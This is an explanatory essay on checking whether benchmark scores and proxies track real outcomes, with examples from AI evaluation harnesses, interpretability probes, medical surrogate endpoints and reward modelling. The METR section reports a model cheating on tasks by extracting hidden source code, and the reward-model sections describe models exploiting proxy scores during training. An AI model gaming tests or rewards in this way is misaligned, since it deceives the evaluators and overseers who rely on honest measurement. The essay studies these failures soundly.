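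The scorer graded the report that came with the data. When the researchers submitted correct records with a contradictory report, the score fell by .398.

An evaluator can use a random agent to improve a benchmark before releasing it. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents on psychology experiments, and its developers ran a script that pressed random valid keys. They then tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that the script had passed too easily. In the final version, the script averaged 31.31 points over 100 sessions, so an agent that scores 40 is about 9 points above random.

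### Changing the harness

The script did well on ComtradeBench partly because the harness retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records for every model. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the harness and the scorer separately for seven models. With the original harness, all seven submitted identical data, so they tied under either scorer. Differences appeared only when the models had to do this work themselves and the scorer compared their records with the true ones. Under those conditions, the full set of eight models scored from 0 to .974. The zeros are hard to interpret because a weak model may have made sensible decisions but failed to copy out a long list of records.

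The researchers propose that a score describes the model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness makes some of them, they say the developer should either let the model make them or report the score as the performance of the whole system.

Harnesses also affect scores when they do less of the task for the model. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

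| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, where Astra does better with no reasoning effort than it does with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

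Astra scored 62.7% when it had to manage its own memory through notes, and 99.9% when it played with OpenAI's memory features. The second score is more useful to a customer who will have those features. Neither score measures the model alone, since every harness provides some kind of memory.

A fair comparison between models uses the same harness for both. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch story made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

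Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the official harness discarded the private reasoning that OpenAI's models learn to rely on during training, and eventually their oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its explanation fits Astra's results. The experiment changed both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how much other companies' models would gain from their own memory features, which anyone comparing companies would need to know.

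The files supplied with a task can matter as much as the harness. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave the same agents the same eight tasks in a simulated company, once with all the company's files and once with only a handful that an expert had selected as relevant. Pass rates were about 8 percentage points higher with the selected files. Agents failed 175 checks because they never found the evidence when they had all the files, compared with 63 when they had only the selected ones. An evaluator who supplies only the relevant files therefore removes some of the searching that an office job requires.

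### Changing the scoring rule

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

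| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

The 11.3-hour estimate covers what the model achieved within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. The estimate of over 270 hours includes the model's skill at exploiting flaws in the test, so it depends on how many flaws the test had. Leaving out the cheating attempts would be reasonable if the model had cheated on a random selection of tasks, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

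METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also warns that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the estimate under the usual rule partly depends on the harness.

### Probes and arbitrary labels

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents internally. They often use a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun. An accurate probe might mean that the network represents nouns, or only that the probe is good at learning the task. Removing what the network learned in training and repeating the test can help researchers distinguish the two.

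Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes it, they gave each word an arbitrary label and tested whether a probe could memorise the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. If a probe identifies nouns with 95% accuracy and learns the arbitrary labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is 5 points, and its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

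In Hewitt and Liang's design, a word keeps its arbitrary label in every sentence, so a powerful probe can memorise the label and use it in new sentences. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels across individual examples, the probe can learn nothing that helps with new examples, and even a very powerful probe will score at chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used shuffled labels to test a three-class probe. Average accuracy was .332 with the shuffled labels, compared with .69 to .91 across models with the real ones. The difference makes it less likely that the higher accuracy came from certain errors, such as having the same examples in the training and test data. But it doesn't show that the network had already computed the classes, because a probe that learned to compute them itself would also pass this test.

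When a linear probe can't find a property, this shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

### Untrained networks and frozen dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of breaking a network's activations into understandable parts. They approximate the activations x as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

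x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry d is a direction in the space of activations, and most of the weights z are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each entry represents one concept. To measure this, they have a language model read passages in which an entry is active and describe the entry. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the entry will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the entry's interpretability score.

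*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained versions.

They also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance. The scores may depend on the text itself, because most of the random networks still receive the same input whenever the same word appears, and an entry that is active only for that word is easy to describe.

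A different measure supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, entries tended to respond to one or a few words in all layers. So the trained and random networks differed, but the usual interpretability score didn't detect it.

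Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the trained language model and removed learning from the autoencoder. In their main comparison, these restricted autoencoders scored .87 for interpretability, against .90 for fully trained ones. They scored .69 against .72 on a test of whether single entries identify concepts such as sentiment, and .73 against .72 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

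The restricted versions were less random than these figures suggest. The version that did best on editing started with random dictionary entries, but training could rotate each one by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. With the entries completely fixed, editing scores fell to between .57 and .62, and the share of activation variance that one type of autoencoder reproduced fell from .85 to .58. On the concept test, however, one autoencoder with completely fixed entries matched its fully trained counterpart at .70. The concept test therefore gives little evidence that the trained dictionary entries are meaningful, while the editing test gives rather more.

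Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check whether the learned dictionaries matched those directions. In the more realistic version of this test, three of four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The researchers say their results are evidence against the evaluation methods, not against sparse autoencoders in general.

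### When a removal misleads

Removing information often produces an input unlike anything the model was trained on. If an evaluator asks about a missing image, the model may say that there isn't one instead of answering. Its score will then fall to zero even if it could have guessed most of the answers from the text. The evaluator can reduce this problem by requiring an answer and by trying several kinds of removal, such as a black image, a blurred image and no image. If the score falls by a similar amount each time, the drop is less likely to be due to the strangeness of one particular input.

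Removing too little information can make a test seem not to need it when it does. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Randomly deleting three-quarters of the pieces into which the models divide an image reduced accuracy by only about 3%. The remaining quarter of a photograph may well show enough of a dog to recognise it, so this result doesn't establish the study's suggestion that the benchmark may not depend on vision. Removing the whole image would be a better test. If accuracy on the yes/no questions stayed well above 50%, the models would have to be using something other than the image.

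Deleting the known cell-division genes from breast cancer signatures failed to remove the cell-division signal because so many other genes carried it too. Neural networks can also hold the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction from a network's activations doesn't test whether the network needs the information. The remedy, as the title suggests, is to train a new probe after the deletion. If the new probe can still read the information, the deletion didn't remove it, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the network needs it.

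### Reporting a score beside its baseline

Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 four-option questions about images, with and without the image, and gets these invented results:

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 150 | 130 | 280 |
| Wrong with the image | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The model scores 70% with the image and 45% without it, and chance is 25%. The image adds 25 percentage points. Because both scores come from the same questions, the standard error of the difference depends on the questions where the result changed. With b questions that the image turned from wrong to right, c that it turned from right to wrong, and n in total, the standard error is

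√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(130 + 30 − 25)/400, or about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 31 points. The developer could write: "The model scored 70% with the image and 45% without it. Guessing would score 25%. The image added 25 points (95% interval 19 to 31)." The developer could not conclude that the model ignored the image in the other 45% of the test, because it may have used the image for many of the 150 questions that it could also answer without it.

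Developers who want a single number can rescale the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) calculates the share of the gap between a trivial baseline and a perfect score that a model closes:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

In the image example, the result is 60% if the baseline is guessing and 45% if it is the model's own score without the image, so the developer has to say which baseline they used. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes about −5% when the baseline is the do-nothing agent.

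The rescaled number is misleading when the baseline is close to the maximum. On ComtradeBench, Claude beat the script by 0.7 points out of a possible 3.2, which rescales to 22% and looks like a respectable gain. Readers who also see the raw scores, 97.5 for Claude and 96.8 for the script, can see that the benchmark barely distinguishes the two.

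## Changing the proxy and seeing whether the outcome follows

Ablations can show whether a score depends on an ability, but not whether raising the score will improve anything else. The best evidence that a proxy can replace the outcome comes from experiments that deliberately change the proxy and measure both.

### Why a good predictor can fail

Many patients with operable breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If the tissue removed in surgery shows no remaining cancer, doctors call this a pathological complete response. In 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events as those without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses didn't reliably prevent these events. A treatment's effect on the response rate accounted for only 3% of the variation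 between trials in its effect on event-free survival (95% interval 0 to 25%).

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain how this can happen. The association among patients may come from confounding, since someone with a mild cancer is more likely both to have a complete response and to survive, whichever drug they take. A drug may also affect survival independently of the tumour's response, for example through a toxic side effect that kills some patients years later.

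Doctors' reactions to the marker can hide a real benefit too. Suppose 40% of patients respond completely to drug A and 20% to drug B, and that 90% of complete responders and 70% of the others survive for five years. Five-year survival is then 78% with drug A and 74% with drug B. Now suppose doctors give everyone without a complete response a more aggressive treatment after surgery, which raises their survival to 90%. Survival is then 90% with either drug, so the difference in response rates no longer predicts a difference in survival.

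### Prentice's criteria and the proportion explained

Researchers usually state Prentice's criteria for a surrogate endpoint as four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no difference to the true endpoint.

The fourth condition requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews these methods, calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The condition is also hard to establish, because a trial with too few patients may find no remaining effect even if one exists.

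Statisticians later proposed measuring how much of the effect passes through the surrogate:

proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ total treatment effect)

For example, if a drug lengthens survival by 10 months overall, but by only 4 months when researchers compare patients with the same value of the marker, the proportion explained is 60%.

### The surrogate paradox

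A treatment can improve a marker that predicts better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that higher values of the outcome are better, that treatment is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and that

outcome = 0.5 × marker − 3 × treatment

Suppose too that the treatment raises the marker by 4. Within each group, each additional unit of the marker predicts an outcome half a unit better. If the marker averages 10 in untreated patients, it averages 14 in treated ones. The average outcome is 5 without treatment and 7 − 3 = 4 with it, so the treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome by 1.

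The total effect is −1 and the effect after adjusting for the marker is −3, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−3)/(−1) = −2. A real proportion can't be negative, but this one is because the treatment has opposing effects, a gain of 2 through the marker and a loss of 3 by another route. The table shows the results for other treatments that have the same direct harm but raise the marker by different amounts.

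| Effect on the marker | Effect on the outcome | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | Undefined |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

The marker contributes the same amount to the effect in every row, but the "proportion" ranges from −200% to 400%. It varies most when the total effect is close to zero, which is when a trial is least able to measure it.

Even the direct harm of 3 may not be what it seems. Suppose the marker does nothing at all, and both it and the outcome depend on the patient's underlying health:

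marker = health + 4 × treatment

outcome = 0.5 × health − 1 × treatment

Replacing health with marker − 4 × treatment in the second line gives outcome = 0.5 × marker − 3 × treatment, which is the original equation. The treatment's direct harm is now only 1. The other 2 appear because treated patients are less healthy than untreated patients with the same marker. For example, a treated patient with a marker of 14 is only as healthy as an untreated one with a marker of 10.

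A trial of this treatment would produce the same data under either explanation, but the explanations imply different results for other ways of raising the marker. A diet that raised it by 4 and had no other effect would improve the outcome by 2 if the marker affects the outcome and by nothing if it doesn't. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that adjusting for a surrogate isn't equivalent to controlling it in an experiment. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but not the treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value afterwards.

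### Validation across many trials

Because of these problems, statisticians now prefer to compare the results of many randomised trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line that predicts one effect from the other:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker + error

The trial-level R² is the share of variation in the treatments' effects on the outcome that the line accounts for. In the example with a direct harm of 3, the five treatments lie exactly on a line with a = −3 and b = 0.5, so the trial-level R² is 1. The marker fails Prentice's fourth condition, but a new treatment's effect on the marker would still perfectly predict its effect on the outcome, provided the treatment had the same direct harm. The line also gives the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts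 a worthwhile effect on the outcome. If any benefit is worthwhile, the threshold here is just above 6. With real data, the threshold is higher because the prediction is uncertain.

Buyse and colleagues contrast complete response with disease-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer returns or the patient dies. Eight trials with 21,480 patients tested treatments for HER2-positive early breast cancer. Disease-free survival correlated at .90 with overall survival among patients, and the trial-level R² was .85 (.67 to 1.00), although this analysis excluded one outlying trial. It took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the proxy might halve the length of a trial. The two measures agree partly because a death without a relapse counts towards both.

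A marker can also become a weaker predictor as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse) had a trial-level R² of .98 in 10 trials from a period when doctors had few drugs to offer after the cancer progressed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was .46 (.24 to .68). Better treatments after progression had become available by then, which may have weakened the link between delaying progression and living longer.

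ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, set up a task force on surrogate endpoints in 2024. In its report, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, rank the evidence in three levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Across randomised trials, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome |
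| 2 | Patients with better values of the surrogate have better outcomes |
| 3 | The link is biologically plausible |

They consider plausibility necessary but not sufficient, and warn that economic models with only level 2 evidence are particularly vulnerable to the surrogate paradox. About 60% of US approvals of new drugs in the past two decades relied on surrogate endpoints, and recent studies found that most of these surrogates lacked high-level validation.

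The task force also warns against fitting an ordinary regression line to the trials' results, because each result is an estimate. Random error in the estimated effects on the marker flattens the line. The same patients also supply both estimates, so if the treated group in one trial happens to contain healthier people, the treatment will look better on both the marker and the outcome. Enough chance imbalances like this could produce a trial-level correlation even for a useless marker. The task force therefore recommends models that account for the errors in both estimates and the correlation between those errors.

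Agencies disagree about how strong the trial-level relationship must be. Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, sets a minimum for the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval. Guidance for its English counterpart, NICE, says a threshold may be unnecessary and recommends examining the predictions and their uncertainty. The second approach seems better suited to most decisions, since a high R² can come with predictions too imprecise to use, especially with only eight or ten trials.

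Validating a proxy is hardest for the first drug of a new class, because there are no earlier trials of that class. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe statistical models that borrow information from other classes without assuming that the relationship between proxy and outcome is identical across them. But no model can reveal a direct harm that only the new drug causes.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

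In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the main results. The trial randomly assigned 1,498 people with at least six extra beats an hour to either encainide or flecainide (755 people) or a placebo (743). The investigators stopped this comparison after an average of 10 months of follow-up because people taking the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9).

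The investigators then compared another drug, ethmozine, with a placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they stopped this trial early too, because the ethmozine group had more deaths and cardiac arrests, even though the drug suppressed the extra beats.

CAST leaves open whether extra beats are themselves harmful. Suppressing them may help a little while the drugs' other effects do more harm, or the beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs almost certainly did some direct harm. Before the trial began, safety data had linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. A patient can decide whether to take flecainide without knowing which explanation is right, but a company developing a drug that suppresses extra beats in a completely different way needs to know.

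The trial also enrolled only people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's results to other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle and stable coronary disease, without direct evidence. The harm may well occur in some of those patients too, but CAST didn't measure it.

### HDL cholesterol and Mendelian randomisation

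In observational studies, people with one standard deviation more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, had 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62). This association encouraged companies to develop drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

In a trial that *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* summarises, people with inherited high cholesterol had an average HDL of 81.5 mg/dL on a statin plus the CETP inhibitor torcetrapib, against 52.4 on the statin alone. But *CANHEART* reports that CETP inhibitors and niacin, which also raises HDL, had consistently failed to improve patients' health in several large randomised trials. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, so even if a drug like this had prevented heart attacks, a trial wouldn't have shown that HDL was responsible.

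Geneticists can test the marker without a drug, by a method called Mendelian randomisation. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. Whether a child inherits a variant that raises HDL is therefore a matter of chance, and doesn't depend on the child's later diet, income or exercise. If HDL protects the heart, people with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. The reasoning requires three assumptions:

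- The variant changes the marker.
- The variant and the outcome have no common cause. Ancestry can break this assumption, because some populations differ both in how common a variant is and in how common the disease is.
- The variant affects the outcome only through the marker.

If the assumptions of Mendelian randomization hold, the marker's effect on the log odds of disease equals the variant's effect on those log odds divided by its effect on the marker.

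Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL in 2012. One variant of a gene called LIPG raises HDL by about .29 standard deviations. If the observational association, an odds ratio of .62 per standard deviation, were entirely causal, carriers' odds of a heart attack should be .87 times other people's (.62 to the power .29). In a comparison of 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who hadn't, the odds ratio was .99 (.88 to 1.11).

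They also combined 14 common variants into a genetic score for HDL. *CANHEART* compares the results with those for LDL:

| One standard deviation more of | Observational odds ratio | Genetic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | .62 (.58–.66) | .93 (.68–1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

The LDL row shows that the method can detect an effect. The HDL result narrowly rules out the observational estimate of .62, but not a smaller benefit, such as an odds ratio of .75.

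The result for the LIPG variant hasn't held up. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* repeated the comparison with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease and 424,528 controls, and found an odds ratio of .90 (.86 to .95). If the variant raises HDL by .29 standard deviations, that is an odds ratio of about .70 per standard deviation (.59 to .84), and the interval includes the observational figure of .62.

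However, the variant may violate the third assumption, which researchers often check by looking for associations with other risk factors. An earlier study of 25,012 people found no significant association between the variant and triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* used several much larger datasets and found that the variant raises triglycerides. High triglycerides probably increase the risk of heart disease, so they could be hiding part of a benefit from HDL. The variant might also have protective effects that nobody has identified, in which case the benefit wouldn't come from HDL.

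Genetics has therefore not shown HDL to be irrelevant. But a drug company wants to know whether raising HDL with a drug prevents heart attacks, and the failed drug trials are much better evidence on that than any genetic study. HDL can still help predict who will have a heart attack.

### Managing training load in youth football

Statistical artefacts make the acute:chronic workload ratio's association with injury hard to interpret, but managing the ratio might still keep players healthy. Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 482 elite youth footballers in Norway (*Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?*, 2020). They randomised teams, not players, because teammates train together. Coaches of 18 teams planned training for a 10-month season with software that warned them if a player's ratio would fall below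 0.8 or rise above 1.5. Coaches of the other 16 teams planned as usual. Once a month, players reported any injury, illness or other health problem from the previous week.

| | Load management | Usual training | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) |
| Substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | 0.88 (0.72–1.06) |

Taken at face value, the first interval excludes a reduction of more than 9% in health problems overall, whereas the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 40% reduction. The second interval, for substantial problems (those that moderately or severely reduce a player's training or performance), is much less conclusive. It is compatible with load management preventing more than a quarter of these problems or making them slightly more common.

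The intervals also don't account for problems with how the trial went. Nine teams withdrew shortly after randomisation, seven of them from the load management group. Players in that group answered 62% of the health questionnaires, compared with 76% in the other group. If the players who didn't answer differed in health from those who did, the comparison is biased, and the direction isn't obvious.

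A more basic limitation is that the usual-training group didn't record its training load, so nobody knows whether the programme changed the ratio. Only five coaches said they had used the software to plan every week. If players in both groups had similar ratios, the trial is weak evidence about whether changing the ratio would change their health. It does suggest that a club would gain little from giving its coaches this software and these thresholds. A programme with other thresholds or a different measure of load might do better.

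### Training an AI model to raise a score

AI developers change proxies constantly, because training a model means adjusting it to improve a score. The score often comes from a reward model, which the developer trains on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The predicted reward is a proxy for people's judgement.

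A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when answers are optimised against it. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose predicted reward and true quality are normally distributed and correlate at .6. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the highest predicted reward, although the answer's true quality is two standard deviations below average.

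| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance of choosing a trick answer | Average true quality of the choice (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.5 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | −2.0 |

Predicted reward rises with each row of the table, while true quality rises at first and then falls sharply. An evaluator who checked the reward model on 200 randomly chosen answers would probably see no trick answers and would report the correlation of .6.

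*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same pattern exactly in a small artificial model. When the proxy overrated rare bad outputs, selection raised true reward from about .31 to .68 and then, as it became more intense, lowered it towards .10, so a developer can't assume early gains will continue. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start.

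Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. They labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on those labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they selected the answer that each small model scored highest out of up to 8,192, and scored the selected answers with the large model.

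They express optimisation as K, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from what the AI model would normally write. For best-of-N,

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

so choosing from 10 answers gives K = 1.4 and choosing from 8,192 gives K = 8. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues had found that true reward rises roughly with the square root of K and then stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues show mathematically that, in a simplified setting, the largest possible gain from M labelled comparisons grows roughly as

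√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't be expected to help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify the best remaining answer. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%.

In the experiments with the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, log M for 99.0% and √M for 80.3%. These results show that returns diminish sharply, but √log M and log M fit too similarly to establish the exact formula. The "true" reward came from another AI model, and people might disagree with both models about the same answers. If so, actual quality could start falling earlier than the experiments suggest.

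A developer usually can't measure true reward at every step, because that would require constant expert judgement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested whether occasional updates to a proxy are enough, with a stronger model standing in for the expert. When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the trained model began to exploit it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating the proxy with new scores corrected it, but the model soon exploited the new version too. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback took longer to be exploited. Better proxies generally correlated more closely with the expert's scores, so checking the correlation before training is a useful first screen, but it can't replace measuring the expert's scores during training.

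### Giving every model the same practice

Training can also raise a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. König and colleagues cite evidence that the training data of newer models increasingly resembles benchmark tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models extra training before comparing them, which can show how much of a gap in scores comes from training on data like this.

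Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 60%. An evaluator gives both the same practice on the task and tests them again. If they now score 75% and 74%, most of the original gap came from preparation. If they score 80% and 70%, preparation for this task probably doesn't explain the gap.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that when models practise on example questions and answers, the result can depend heavily on the examples. When researchers trained the same base model on different reasoning datasets, its performance varied substantially. Suitable examples also may not exist. For instance, MMLU tests general knowledge, but its training data mostly exercises reading comprehension. In a field such as clinical decision-making, experts would have to write the examples at great expense. The study therefore prepares each model with reinforcement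 learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. As its title indicates, it concludes that familiarity with the task distorts benchmark results.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

The largest AI models are so expensive to train that developers can rarely repeat the training to test a change. They usually test it on small models and assume the effect will carry over to large ones.

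This works best for predicting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss tends to follow a power law. Above some minimum, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies it by roughly the same factor, so a developer can extend the trend from small models to large ones. König and colleagues mention a developer who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

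A developer choosing between two options needs to know which will be better at full size, and the ranking may change as size increases. Suppose that with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, dataset A gives losses of 1.00, .80 and .64 above the minimum, while dataset B gives 1.10, .83 and .62. A developer who tested only the two smaller sizes and picked the dataset with the lower loss would choose A, but one who extended both trends would correctly choose B.

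Extrapolating a trend works only if the rest of the training setup stays the same. According to König and colleagues, several studies found that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mix of training data is unchanged. Small-model experiments on which data to use can also fail to predict results when other training settings change. And if an ability appears only above a certain model size, researchers can't use smaller models to find out what affects it.

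The developer can't tell from small models alone whether their results carry over to larger ones, so it has to train some larger ones too. It makes sense to validate the small-model results the way a surrogate is validated across trials. Suppose the developer has tested ten changes at both sizes, and the changes that helped the small models most also helped the large ones most. A small-model result for an eleventh change of the same kind is then worth trusting. If all ten were changes to the learning rate, though, they would provide little evidence about a new source of data.

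Developers sometimes save money by keeping the large model and using a cheaper version of the change or the measurement. For example, researchers who study whether models leak private data often train a finished model on that data several times, because they can't afford to repeat the original training. A model remembers text it has seen repeatedly much better than text it saw once, early in a long training run, so these experiments tend to overestimate the leakage. Other researchers estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. König and colleagues report that these estimates fail for the best-performing models, so a developer relying on them could overlook the best model.

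## Comparing benchmark scores with results in real work

The most direct way to check an AI benchmark is to compare its scores with results in the work it is meant to represent, much as medical researchers compare a surrogate endpoint with survival. Even benchmarks that imitate paid work need this check, because their developers choose the tasks and how to score them.

The comparison needs an outcome judged independently of the benchmark's scoring. If a benchmark scores code with automated tests, and the evaluator uses similar tests to decide whether the code was useful at work, the two results will agree even if nobody wants the code. The comparison also needs a group that does the same work without the model, because people might have succeeded anyway. Reviewers should also judge human work by the same standard, so that the model's results have a baseline. If they reject 40% of a model's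 reports and 35% of those written by experienced colleagues, the model's rejection rate is only slightly higher than the human one.

### Automated tests and maintainers' decisions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests decide whether it fixes the problem. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project.)

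Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, without telling them which these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

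The models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7) after it. Without the human patches, METR would have attributed to the models about 11 points that seem to come from strict or inconsistent reviewing. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that the maintainers would have accepted patches for about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

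METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. This seems reasonable, because maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one.

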